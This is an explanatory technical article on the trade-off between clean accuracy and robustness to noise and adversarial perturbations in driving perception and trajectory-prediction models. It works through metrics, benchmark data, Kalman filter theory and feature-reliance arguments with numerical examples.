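# Accuracy and robustness trade-offs in learned prediction models for autonomous driving

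## What do driving models predict, and how are accuracy and robustness measured?

Engineers want the learned models in a self-driving car to be both accurate and robust. A model is accurate if its outputs are close to the truth on ordinary test data, and robust if they stay close when its input is slightly wrong, whether because of fog on a camera, a pedestrian detected half a second late, or an error designed to mislead it. These goals can conflict. A model tuned for the lowest average error on clean data may fail badly on slightly faulty inputs, and training it to handle them may raise its average error. How serious the conflict looks depends a good deal on which models are compared and how their performance is measured.

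### The processing chain

The two most important kinds of learned model are perception models and trajectory predictors. A perception model turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into detected objects, each with a position and a class such as "car" or "cyclist". A tracker then links detections from successive moments into one history per object. A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of road users, usually with a map, and outputs their likely paths over the next few seconds. Finally, a planner chooses the car's own path. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this division into modules back to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the American driverless-car races that began in 2004. Some newer systems train all the modules together, and others go straight from sensor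 data to a driving plan with no explicit prediction step, but most research on prediction still treats the predictor as a separate part.

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) defines the predictor as a function M that takes X, the states of all road users over a window of past time steps, and returns an estimate of Y, their states over future time steps. A state contains a position and often a speed and heading. In Argoverse 2, a public dataset from the self-driving company Argo AI (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a predictor receives five seconds of past positions and must predict the next six seconds. At ten samples a second, that is 50 past positions and 60 future ones. Most current predictors return several candidate paths, commonly six, each with a confidence score, because a car nearing a junction may turn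 or go straight and its past motion often doesn't show which it will do.

Errors enter at every stage. For sensors, *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists changes in weather and light, noise from faulty or shaken hardware, and misalignment, as when a rough road upsets the calibration between a camera and a lidar. For trackers, *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), which uses pedestrian data, describes jittering positions, dropped detections, and identity switches, in which the tracker confuses two people and joins the history of one to the other. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that predictors that relied on tracks became less accurate when a real tracker's output replaced the dataset's own tracks.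 Its examples come from crowded scenes with identity switches. Maps can also be wrong, and so can positions that other vehicles send by radio, since any error in the sender's own location carries over to everything it reports.

The sizes of these errors differ widely. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) model the error of the car's own sensors as growing with distance, with a standard deviation of 14 centimetres at 140 metres. They consider standard deviations of up to 2 metres for positions relayed by radio, and up to 5 metres in a stress test.

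The effect of position errors depends on their timing as well as their size. Many experiments add a new random error to every position, but Da Silva Martins and colleagues point out that a real tracker's error tends to persist from one moment to the next, because tracking filters have inertia. Independent errors of half a metre, a tenth of a second apart, can make a parked car appear to jump around at 7 metres per second. A slow drift of the same size is harder to spot, because it shifts the whole history sideways and leaves the apparent speed almost right.

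The tracker's output passes through the predictor to the planner. When the car then brakes or swerves, other drivers react and the sensors record a changed scene. Closed-loop testing includes this feedback. Most predictor benchmarks are open loop, meaning they replay recorded traffic and compare each prediction with what happened next.

### Scoring a path and scoring a detection

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions along a path, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point. Suppose a car bears gently left, so that after one, two and three seconds it is 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead and 0, 1 and 3 metres to the left. If a model predicts the forward distances correctly but no leftward movement, its errors are 0, 1 and 3 metres. The ADE is about 1.33 metres and the FDE is 3 metres.

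If the predictor instead offers six paths, including the straight one, the best might turn a little too sharply and be off by 0, 0.5 and 1 metre, while the other five all end further from the truth. Only the best path counts towards minADE6 and minFDE6, so minADE6 is 0.5 metres and minFDE6 is 1 metre. Definitions of minADE6 vary slightly. Salehi and colleagues average the error along the path with the nearest end point, while Waymo's benchmark takes the lowest average error of any path. The miss rate is the share of cases in which every predicted path ends more than 2 metres from the true end point. This case is a hit because the best path ends 1 metre away, but it would have been a miss with the straight path alone.

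Best-of-six scores count only the most accurate of a predictor's six paths, even if the predictor did not rank it first. For DeMo++, a predictor near the top of the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, Salehi and colleagues report a final error of 1.12 metres for the best of six paths and 3.70 metres for the path with the highest confidence. The corresponding miss rates are 12% and 55%. A planner that acted on the most confident path alone would be subject to the higher error and miss rate.

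An average error also combines road users for whom the same error can have different consequences. Wilson and colleagues tested a simple method that looks up similar past motion and found a minFDE6 of 1.31 metres for pedestrians and 5.87 metres for vehicles, mostly because pedestrians move slowly. They warn against concluding that pedestrian prediction is solved, since a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a car.

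Object detectors require a different score because they can miss real objects or report objects that do not exist. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Each detection has a confidence score, and as the minimum confidence required is lowered, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this value over object classes, often given on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

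Benchmarks differ in what they count as a correct detection. Song and colleagues explain that the nuScenes driving dataset matches a detection to an object by the distance between their centres on the ground, while other benchmarks require the two boxes to overlap by some amount. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. Waymo also uses the name mAP (mean average precision) for a score of predicted paths, which averages over kinds of manoeuvre such as left turns and U-turns and has little to do with detection.

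### Benchmark data are cleaner than the road

Clean accuracy is a model's performance on unperturbed test data, which have often been processed to reduce perception errors. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) describes how this was done for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A detector proposes objects in each lidar frame, a tracker links them across frames, and another network refines each object's position using every frame in its track, including those recorded later. Because this software doesn't have to run in real time, it can be far larger than anything on board the car. Ettinger and colleagues chose this approach so that researchers could study how road users behave without having to deal with perception noise, and they note that most other datasets at the time contained the errors of onboard systems. A predictor tested on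 data refined this way receives better histories than the same car could have produced while driving.

Argoverse 2 lies in between. Its tracks come from a tracking algorithm, and the Argo team then removed short-lived tracks and smoothed the positions over time. Wilson and colleagues state that the tracks still contain "errors typical of a real-time 3D tracking method" and expect a good predictor to cope with them. Salehi and colleagues call the original data noise-free, which can only mean that they added no noise to it.

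The selection of road users also makes the inputs cleaner than they would be in ordinary driving. Argoverse 2 scores predictions only for road users who were in view for the full eleven seconds, which excludes a child who steps out from behind a van with half a second of history. The traffic is harder than average, however, because the team searched its recordings for sharp turns, crowded scenes and unusual road users. A good score thus reflects skill with difficult behaviour but is little evidence of skill with poor observations.

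### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and new places

A perturbation is a change to a model's input that leaves the correct answer the same, or nearly so. This is simple with images, since adding snow to a photograph does not change where the car is. It is harder with tracks, the records of a vehicle's past positions. Shifting a track by a few centimetres does not change the vehicle's true future, but bending it far enough makes it describe a car that has begun to turn, so the prediction should change. Hagenus and colleagues therefore stress that altered tracks should stay close to the original and within what a real vehicle could drive.

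Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance under a perturbation of a stated kind and size. A claim of robustness means little without both, because a model can withstand one perturbation and fail under another.

A corruption is a perturbation that isn't designed to make the model fail, such as sensor noise, fog, a late detection or a missing camera. Corruption tests measure how much performance drops, on average, under ordinary faults of a given strength. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) use 15 types of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. They ask developers not to train on any of the 15, so that the results indicate how well a detector will handle types of corruption that weren't in its training data.

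An adversarial perturbation is a change to the model's input, chosen within a size limit to make the model's error as large as possible. A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, but not how often one will occur on the road. A failed attack proves little, since a better search might have succeeded. The result also depends on the limit, which is why Hagenus and colleagues insist on stating precisely what the attacker may change.

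Moving a model to a new city or dataset is a distribution shift, which tests whether the patterns it learned in one place hold in another. The new scenes have their own correct answers and no unaltered originals to compare them with, so the results are harder to interpret. Wilson and colleagues trained a predictor called WIMP on the older Argoverse 1 data and tested it on Argoverse 2. Its minFDE6 was 6.82 metres, against 2.91 for the same design trained on Argoverse 2. Much of that gap arose because the older data had taught the model to predict three seconds ahead, while the test required six. Over three seconds, the model's error was 1.88 metres on Argoverse 2, compared with 1.14 on Argoverse 1. Even this smaller gap combines the effect of unfamiliar scenes with that of harder ones.

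### Why the choice of measure matters

Relative degradation, the perturbed score divided by the clean score, can rank a less accurate detector as more robust. If detector A scores 70 mAP on clean images and 49 on corrupted ones, and detector B scores 60 and 45, the ratio is 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B. B's ratio is higher only because its clean score is lower. A scores higher on both clean and corrupted images, so it is the better choice on these figures.

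Something similar happens with real detectors. Michaelis and colleagues tested two standard designs, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, on a general collection of photographs, using the same underlying image network in both.

| Detector | Clean score | Corrupted score | Ratio | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 70 | 49 | 0.70 | 21 |
| B (invented) | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 0.502 | 18.1 |
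| Cascade R-CNN | 40.4 | 20.1 | 0.497 | 20.3 |

Cascade R-CNN has a slightly lower ratio and loses more points under corruption, yet it scores higher on both clean and corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by the corrupted score and report the ratio beside it, which seems the right priority. The "relative corruption error" that Song and colleagues describe is one minus the ratio, so it has the same weakness.

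Errors in metres raise a related problem, because a very low clean error inflates the ratio of noisy to clean error. In Salehi and colleagues' figures, 2-metre radio noise triples the final error of DeMo++ on the best-of-six score, an increase of 2.3 metres. On the most confident path, the error grows by a factor of 2.4, an increase of 5.3 metres. The best-of-six score therefore degrades more by ratio but less in metres.

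The choice between models is difficult only when their ranking changes between good and bad conditions. If A's mAP had fallen to 42, B would be the better detector in bad conditions and A in good ones. A would still have the higher average mAP unless more than about 77% of the images were corrupted. But the average may be the wrong thing to maximise for a car, since the bad conditions may be the ones in which people get hurt.

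### Two claims under one name

Researchers use "trade-off between accuracy and robustness" for two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that models with higher clean accuracy are more fragile than models with lower clean accuracy. Researchers can test this by perturbing the inputs of trained models and comparing the results. The outcome can depend on the choice of measure, as with A and B, where the more accurate detector is more fragile by ratio but has the higher corrupted score. The models also usually differ in size, design and training data at once, so a pattern among them may not be due to accuracy. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors with higher clean scores tended to have higher corrupted scores too.

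The other claim is that making a given model more robust lowers its accuracy on clean data. This claim compares versions of the model that share the same design and data but differ in how they are trained, for instance with added perturbed examples, or in how they run, for instance by averaging outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Hagenus and colleagues report that training on perturbations often lowers performance on clean data.

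Either claim can hold without the other. For example, robust training might take detector A from 70 to 68 on clean images and from 49 to 58 on corrupted ones, and detector B from 60 to 58 and from 45 to 52. Each would lose two points of clean accuracy, but A would still beat B on both kinds of image. Conversely, the most accurate predictors might be fragile merely because their developers never trained them on noisy tracks, in which case adding noise to their training could make them more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. An engineer picking a model from a leaderboard needs to know how the models differ, while one deciding whether to retrain an existing model with noise needs to know how much accuracy it will lose.

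## Why can the most accurate estimator be the most sensitive to noise?

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even in a predictor that uses only a car's past positions and no neural network. Suppose a tracker reports the position of a car on a straight road every 0.1 seconds, and a predictor has to estimate where the car will be in 3 seconds. One method calculates the car's speed from the last two positions and assumes it stays constant. Another fits a straight line to the last 50 positions, about five seconds of driving, and extends the line.

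### Extrapolating from two points or fifty

If the car accelerates at 1 m/s² from a current speed of v m/s, it will travel 3v + 4.5 metres in the next 3 seconds. If the reported positions are exact, the last two give its average speed over the previous tenth of a second, v − 0.05 m/s. The two-point forecast is therefore 3v − 0.15 metres, which is 4.65 metres too short.

The fitted line does much worse, because its slope matches the car's speed at the middle of the window, 2.45 seconds ago, when the car was 2.45 m/s slower. Over 3 seconds, the outdated speed adds 7.35 metres of error, and the car's acceleration during that time adds another 4.5 metres. The line also ends 1.96 metres behind the car's actual position because it is a straight fit to a curved history, which brings the total error to 13.81 metres.

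The two-point forecast adds 30 times the last step to the latest position, so it equals 31 times the latest position minus 30 times the one before. If an independent random error with standard deviation σ is added to every position, the forecast gains a random error with standard deviation √(31² + 30²)σ, about 43σ, because independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares. For the fitted line, the standard regression formula gives √(1/50 + 5.45²/104.1)σ, about 0.55σ. Here 5.45 seconds is the time from the middle of the window to the moment predicted, and 104.1 is the sum of the squared distances of the 50 sample times from that middle.

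Each method's mean squared error is the square of its clean error plus the square of its random error. The two methods are therefore equally accurate when 4.65² + 1861σ² = 13.81² + 0.31σ², which gives σ ≈ 0.30 metres. The two-point method is more accurate when σ is smaller than this, and the fitted line is more accurate when σ is larger.

The table also includes lines fitted to the last 10 and 20 positions. It uses Salehi and colleagues' noise levels of 0.14 metres for a car's own sensors at long range and 2 metres for positions relayed by radio.

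| Positions used | Clean error (m) | Noise multiplied by | Typical error, σ = 0.14 m | σ = 0.3 m | σ = 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.65 | 43.1 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 86.4 |
| 10 | 5.91 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 7.64 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 13.81 | 0.55 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.9 |

Each step down the table increases clean error and reduces sensitivity to noise, but the size of the trade-off varies widely. Going from 2 positions to 10 adds 1.3 metres of clean error and cuts the effect of noise elevenfold, whereas going from 20 to 50 adds more than 6 metres and cuts it less than threefold. The 10-point line is already more accurate than the two-point method at a noise level of 9 centimetres, so someone who compared only the two extremes would badly overestimate how much clean accuracy must be given up for robustness.

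The crossover also depends on the car's acceleration. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², all the clean errors triple and the crossover between 2 and 50 positions moves to 0.9 metres. If it holds a steady speed, both clean errors are zero and the fitted line is better at any noise level.

A real tracker's errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, and such errors affect the two-point forecast less than independent ones do. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the multiplier falls from 43 to about 10. A constant offset shifts each of the two forecasts only by its own size.

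A more flexible motion model sharpens the trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity to noise. A curve through the last three positions fits constant acceleration exactly, so its error here is zero without noise, but it multiplies noise by about 1,180 and is less accurate than the two-point method once the noise exceeds 4 millimetres. *SANDO* (2026), a trajectory planner for robots among moving obstacles, therefore uses a constant-acceleration model to estimate an obstacle's present motion but a constant-velocity model to predict its future motion. An error in estimated velocity produces a position error proportional to time, while an error δa in acceleration produces one of ½(δa)t². The acceleration estimate is also usually less accurate than the velocity estimate because it depends on second differences of noisy positions.

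### The same effect in pedestrian data

Two-point extrapolation performs well on clean data. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested it on the ETH and UCY datasets, in which people marked pedestrians' positions by hand on video. Predicting 4.8 seconds ahead, it beat every other model that produced a single path, with an ADE of 0.39 metres and an FDE of 0.83 metres. The best neural network among these scored 0.44 and 0.91. Constant acceleration had the highest average FDE of all the models, 2.11 metres. Schöller and colleagues note that their method is sensitive to measurement noise because it does no filtering.

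Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, make the missing comparison on one of the same scenes. They predicted pedestrians' positions 2 seconds ahead, first from the hand-marked positions and then from positions that a camera-based system had measured with a typical error of 0.59 metres. The error of two-point extrapolation rose from 0.39 to 2.63 metres, more than the 2.36 metres from assuming that each pedestrian stood still. A Kalman filter, which smooths the measurements before extending them, had an error of 1.46 metres.

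Independent errors of 0.59 metres would have produced an error of about 4.6 metres, so the real errors probably persisted from frame to frame. In a second scene, two-point extrapolation was slightly more accurate than assuming the pedestrian would stand still and almost as accurate as the filter (2.12 metres against 2.06), so the size of the effect varies with the measurements. Taiwo and Ekechi also used the true positions to match detections to pedestrians, which removed identity switches from the test.

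### A theorem for linear filters

*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proved that no estimator in a broad class can be both the most accurate and the least sensitive to noise. The examples so far compare only particular methods, so they don't rule out a method that is both.

Linear filters update an estimate each time a measurement arrives. The filter first predicts the new state from the old estimate, then moves the prediction towards the measurement by a fraction called the gain, K. A gain of 1 replaces the prediction with the measurement, and a gain of 0 leaves the prediction unchanged. The Kalman filter is the linear filter whose gain gives the lowest mean squared error for a specified amount of noise. It is common in driving, and *CANMOT* (2026), a study of multi-object tracking, reports that many real-time trackers combine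 a detector with a Kalman filter.

The setting is a system whose state x changes according to x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), where u is a known control input and w is a random disturbance with covariance Q. The sensor output is y(t) = C x(t) + v(t), where v is measurement noise with covariance R. A covariance describes the size of random errors in several quantities and how they vary together; for one quantity, it is the variance. In a driving system, y could be the car's position extracted from camera images by a learned perception model, with R estimated from the model's errors on its training data.

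Al Makdah and colleagues give each filter two scores. P(K) is its long-run mean squared error under the expected noise, and S(K) is the rate at which that error rises with the variance of the measurement noise. They then minimize S(K) among filters whose P(K) does not exceed a limit δ.

They prove that this lowest sensitivity falls strictly as δ increases from the Kalman filter's own error, the smallest allowance any filter can meet, until sensitivity reaches its lowest possible value. Before that point, if a filter has not used its whole error allowance, a small change in its gain can lower its sensitivity further. The least sensitive filter therefore uses the whole allowance, and a larger allowance permits a less sensitive filter.

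### A case with one number

The trade-off can be calculated by hand when the state is a single number. Take a quantity that shrinks by a tenth at each step and receives a random disturbance of variance q, so that x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), and measure it with noise of variance r. Subtracting the true state from the filter's estimate shows that the estimation error e changes as follows, up to a sign that doesn't affect the variance:

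e(t+1) = (1 − K)(0.9e(t) + w(t)) − K v(t+1)

In the long run the variance of e is the same before and after the update, which gives

P = [(1 − K)²q + K²r] / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²]

S = K² / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²]

With q = r = 1, the error P is lowest at the Kalman gain of 0.597, where P = 0.597 and the sensitivity S = 0.411. Lowering the gain to 0.4 gives P = (0.36 + 0.16)/0.7084 = 0.734 and S = 0.16/0.7084 = 0.226, so the error is 23% higher and the sensitivity is 45% lower.

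Because P is linear in r, the error at any other noise level can be calculated from these numbers. It is 0.597 + 0.411(r − 1) for the Kalman filter and 0.734 + 0.226(r − 1) for the second filter. The two are equal at r ≈ 1.74, where the standard deviation of the noise is about a third larger than expected, and above that the second filter has the smaller error.

| Gain | Error P at r = 1 | Sensitivity S | Error at r = 4 |
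|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.827 | 0.817 | 3.28 |
| 0.597 (Kalman) | 0.597 | 0.411 | 1.83 |
| 0.55 | 0.604 | 0.362 | 1.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.734 | 0.226 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.412 | 0.083 | 1.66 |
| 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 5.26 |

The first reductions in sensitivity are nearly free. Lowering the gain from 0.597 to 0.55 raises the error by about 1% and cuts the sensitivity by 12%. This is because the error is at its minimum at the Kalman gain, where its curve is flat, while sensitivity is still sloping. Further reductions cost more and more, until a gain of zero yields a filter that no measurement noise can affect, since it ignores the measurements. (That option exists only because this quantity drifts back towards zero on its own. A car's position does not, and the error of a filter that ignored it would grow without limit.)

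The filter with a gain of 0.9 is both less accurate and more sensitive than the Kalman filter, so the theorem does not imply that the more accurate of any two filters is the more sensitive. It applies to filters that are already as insensitive as their accuracy permits. Making such a filter less sensitive always reduces its accuracy. The theorem therefore supports the claim that making a well-tuned model more robust reduces its accuracy, but it is of little use for predicting how two models from a leaderboard will compare.

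### From estimates to control

Estimation errors matter on the road because a controller acts on the estimate. In the one-number case, suppose a controller applies u = −0.9x̂ at every step to cancel the estimated deviation, where x̂ is the filter's estimate. The remaining deviation is 0.9 times the estimation error plus the new disturbance, so its variance is 0.81P + 1. At the expected noise level, this variance is 1.48 with the Kalman filter and 1.59 with a gain of 0.4. When the noise variance is 4, it is 2.48 with the Kalman filter and 2.14 with a gain of 0.4. The ranking therefore reverses in the closed loop too, though the relative gaps are smaller because the disturbance adds the same variance to both systems.

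Al Makdah and colleagues simulated a vehicle following a path under a controller that relied on the filter's estimates. The Kalman filter gave better control than a less sensitive filter when the noise matched what it was designed for, but worse control when the noise was greater. The pattern was the same when they replaced the invented noise with perception errors from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The first simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the theorem must hold for a linear filter in a linear system. The CARLA result is better evidence, because a perception model's errors need not resemble the noise in the theorem.

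They apply the same reasoning to training data. When a perception model's errors come from a narrow set of conditions, the noise variance appears small, which leads to a high gain. More varied training data make the system more robust but limit its accuracy in ordinary conditions. The same loss of accuracy occurs when developers train trajectory predictors on noisy tracks.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, note that the 2019 result shows a trade-off exists but does not quantify it. Their bounds for linear systems relate the size of the trade-off to how easily the controls can influence the system's state (controllability) and how clearly the measurements reveal that state (observability). In their simulations, the trade-off was more severe when controllability and observability were both poor than when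 only one was.

### Worst-case errors and nonlinear estimators

In the 2019 theorem the noise grows but stays random. An attacker could instead choose each error to do the most damage. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, analyse this case by adding to the measurements the worst perturbation whose total size is at most ε. For an estimate of a single quantity, the mean squared error rises by exactly

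2ε‖L‖ E|e| + ε²‖L‖²

where ‖L‖ is the root of the sum of the squared weights that the estimator places on its measurements, and E|e| is its average absolute error without the attack. The attacker can move the estimate by at most ε‖L‖, and does best to push it in the direction in which it is already wrong.

For the car forecasts, ‖L‖ is the noise multiplier already calculated, 43 for two points and 0.55 for fifty. A perturbation with a total size of 10 centimetres can therefore move the first forecast by 4.3 metres and the second by 5.5 centimetres. If the attacker can shift every position by up to 10 centimetres, the forecasts move by up to 6.1 metres and 33 centimetres. The 33 centimetres for the fitted line is six times the typical effect of random errors of the same size. Random errors partly cancel when averaged over many positions, but an attacker can choose errors that all push the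 forecast the same way. An estimator's resistance to random noise therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to attack.

Zhang and colleagues find that the trade-off is worst when observability is low, meaning that the measurements barely reflect some part of the state. An accurate estimator then has to amplify small differences between measurements, which also amplifies their errors. Speed is one example, when the only data are positions a tenth of a second apart. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) describes the same problem in the labels used for training and testing, where a half-metre position error over a half-second interval can become a velocity error of 1 m/s.

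They also compared four filters in a simulation with a slowly oscillating sensor error. The Kalman filter was best when the noise was purely random, but a filter optimised for a mixture of random and worst-case perturbations did substantially better under the oscillating error. A filter designed only for the worst case was too cautious in both conditions.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two layers of ten neurons, on perturbations generated by 100 steps of a search for the worst input. Its trade-off curve was roughly the same as that of the best linear estimators, and its true curve may be worse, since the search could have missed stronger attacks. In theory, this is expected for a linear system with Gaussian noise, where linear estimators are already optimal for purely random errors and for purely worst-case errors. Traffic is not such a system, because a driver's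 next move depends on the road and on other drivers. A network that uses this information might improve both accuracy and robustness, but it might also rely on patterns that small changes destroy, which is a separate source of fragility.

### If the noise is known

Accuracy and robustness conflict in these results only because the engineer does not know how much noise there will be. If the noise variance in the one-number case rises to 4 and the engineer knows it, they should recompute the Kalman gain. The new gain is 0.347 and gives an error of 1.39, lower than that of any other filter in the table at that noise level.

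In practice that knowledge is hard to get. *CANMOT* measured the errors of detected positions on the nuScenes dataset and found that they differ between classes of object, so a single noise setting for cars and pedestrians must be wrong for at least one of them. The noise also changes with weather and distance. *CalibTrack* (2026), a multi-camera pedestrian tracker, predicts a separate noise covariance for each detection and supplies it to the filter. Alternatively, the filter can estimate the noise from the gap between each measurement and its own prediction. However, a large gap could come from a bad measurement, which calls for a lower gain, or from a car that has just started to turn, which calls for a higher one.

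Inferring the noise also takes time. *Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (2025) simulated noise whose variance jumped from 0.1 to 2.5 and later back. Settings that made the filter adapt faster also made its noise estimate less steady once conditions had settled. An adaptive filter can therefore avoid much of the drawback of a fixed gain, but it must still trade quick reactions to change against good performance when nothing changes.

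Knowing the noise exactly may not be enough to choose the best Kalman filter settings. In *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter*, Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay (2021) show that the true noise covariances are the best settings only if the filter's other assumptions hold, including linear motion and errors that are independent over time. Violations of these assumptions can be easy to miss. For example, a radar's errors in distance and angle may be independent over time but lose that independence when software converts the measurements into x, y and z positions.

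Greenberg and colleagues instead chose the filter's settings by directly minimising its error on training data with known positions. In simulated radar tracking, the resulting filter was more accurate than one given the true noise covariances, even when the test targets moved differently from those in training. The theorem allows this improvement in both accuracy and robustness to one kind of change because the original filter was not optimal. For an engineer with a poorly tuned tracker, better tuning comes before deciding how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

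## Why can a learned model gain accuracy from features that break under small changes?

A highly accurate linear filter is fragile because it reacts strongly to each measurement. A learned model may instead be fragile because it relies on many patterns that are each barely informative but together give the right answer almost every time. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this explanation for image classifiers in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust to attack, though the models also differed in other ways.

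### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues describe a task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In driving, the label could be whether a car at a junction will turn left or right. A strong feature, such as the car's lane, equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features, such as small details of the car's recent motion, are each a random number with mean ηy and variance 1. Because η is small, each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label.

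Suppose there are 100 weak features and η is 0.3. The sign of a single weak feature is right 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean, 0.3y, but its standard deviation is only 0.1 because independent errors partly cancel. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A model trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

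An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.3y to −0.3y. Their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.4 at worst, so its sign does not change.

| Shift in each feature | Accuracy of weak features, averaged | Accuracy of strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95% |
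| 0.2 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 95% |

The strong feature becomes more accurate than the weak features once the shift exceeds about 0.14. Random errors do far less harm if they are independent. When each weak feature gains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6, their average is still right 99.5% of the time. If all 100 features share one random error of that size, accuracy falls to 69%. An ordinary fault can therefore do serious damage if it affects many features in the same way, as a miscalibrated sensor might.

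The combination of strong and weak features with the highest clean accuracy is right 99.95% of the time on clean data but only 0.6% of the time under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ when the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

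Suppose an input's strong feature indicates a left turn but its weak features look like those of a right turn. In clean data, this input is nearly always a right turn with a misleading strong feature, which 5% of right turns have. Under attack, it can also be a left turn whose weak features the attacker has shifted, which is possible for 95% of left turns. The model must give the same answer in both cases because the input is the same, so for each extra clean case it gets right, it gets 19 attacked ones wrong (95 divided by 5). More training data cannot help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows all the probabilities.

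Like the theorem for filters, this result doesn't imply a trade-off between every pair of models. A classifier that used a single weak feature would be right 62% of the time on clean data and 38% under attack, both lower than for a classifier that used the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though only in simple models on an easy task.

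### The same conflict in regression

Trajectory prediction is mostly regression, meaning that the output is a number or position and not a class. Suppose a linear model predicts a value y by w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs x. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε does most damage by changing all of them by the full amount, each in the direction that pushes the prediction further from the truth. This moves the prediction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The worst-case squared loss is therefore

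(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use this formula in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* to study adversarial training. For a linear model, adversarial training means choosing the weights that minimise the average of this loss. A neural network is approximately linear under small enough changes to its input, so the formula also applies roughly to networks, with their local slopes in place of the weights.

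Expanding the square gives the clean squared error plus two terms that grow with the weights. Ordinary training minimises only the clean error. Adversarial training minimises the sum of all three terms, which gives smaller weights but a worse fit to the clean training data, unless several sets of weights fit that data equally well.

The task with strong and weak features has a close counterpart in predicting y, a car's future sideways position in metres. One strong input equals y plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and each of 100 weak inputs equals 0.3y plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Adding up the weak inputs and dividing by 30 gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.33 metres, which is better than the strong input's 0.5 metres. But the weights in this estimate add up to 3.33, so under attack it can move more than three times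 as far as the strong input. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of different mixes of the two estimates when ε is 0.2 metres.

| Share of strong input | ‖w‖₁ | Clean error (m) | Worst-case error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 31% | 2.62 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 1.47 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The mixture with 31% has the lowest clean error, and the one with 80% is close to the best against the attack. Going from 31% to 80% raises clean error by 46% and lowers worst-case error by 13%. Neither estimate alone is a good choice, since some mixture beats it on both measures.

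The penalty on weights resembles that of the Lasso, a standard method that shrinks weights and sets some to zero. On a medical dataset with 442 patients and ten inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the two methods chose almost the same weights. They also prove that if ε is large enough, the best weights are all zero, so the model gives the same answer for every input. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that such a classifier is completely consistent but may be no more accurate than a random guess. A useful definition of robustness must therefore require answers to be correct as well as stable.

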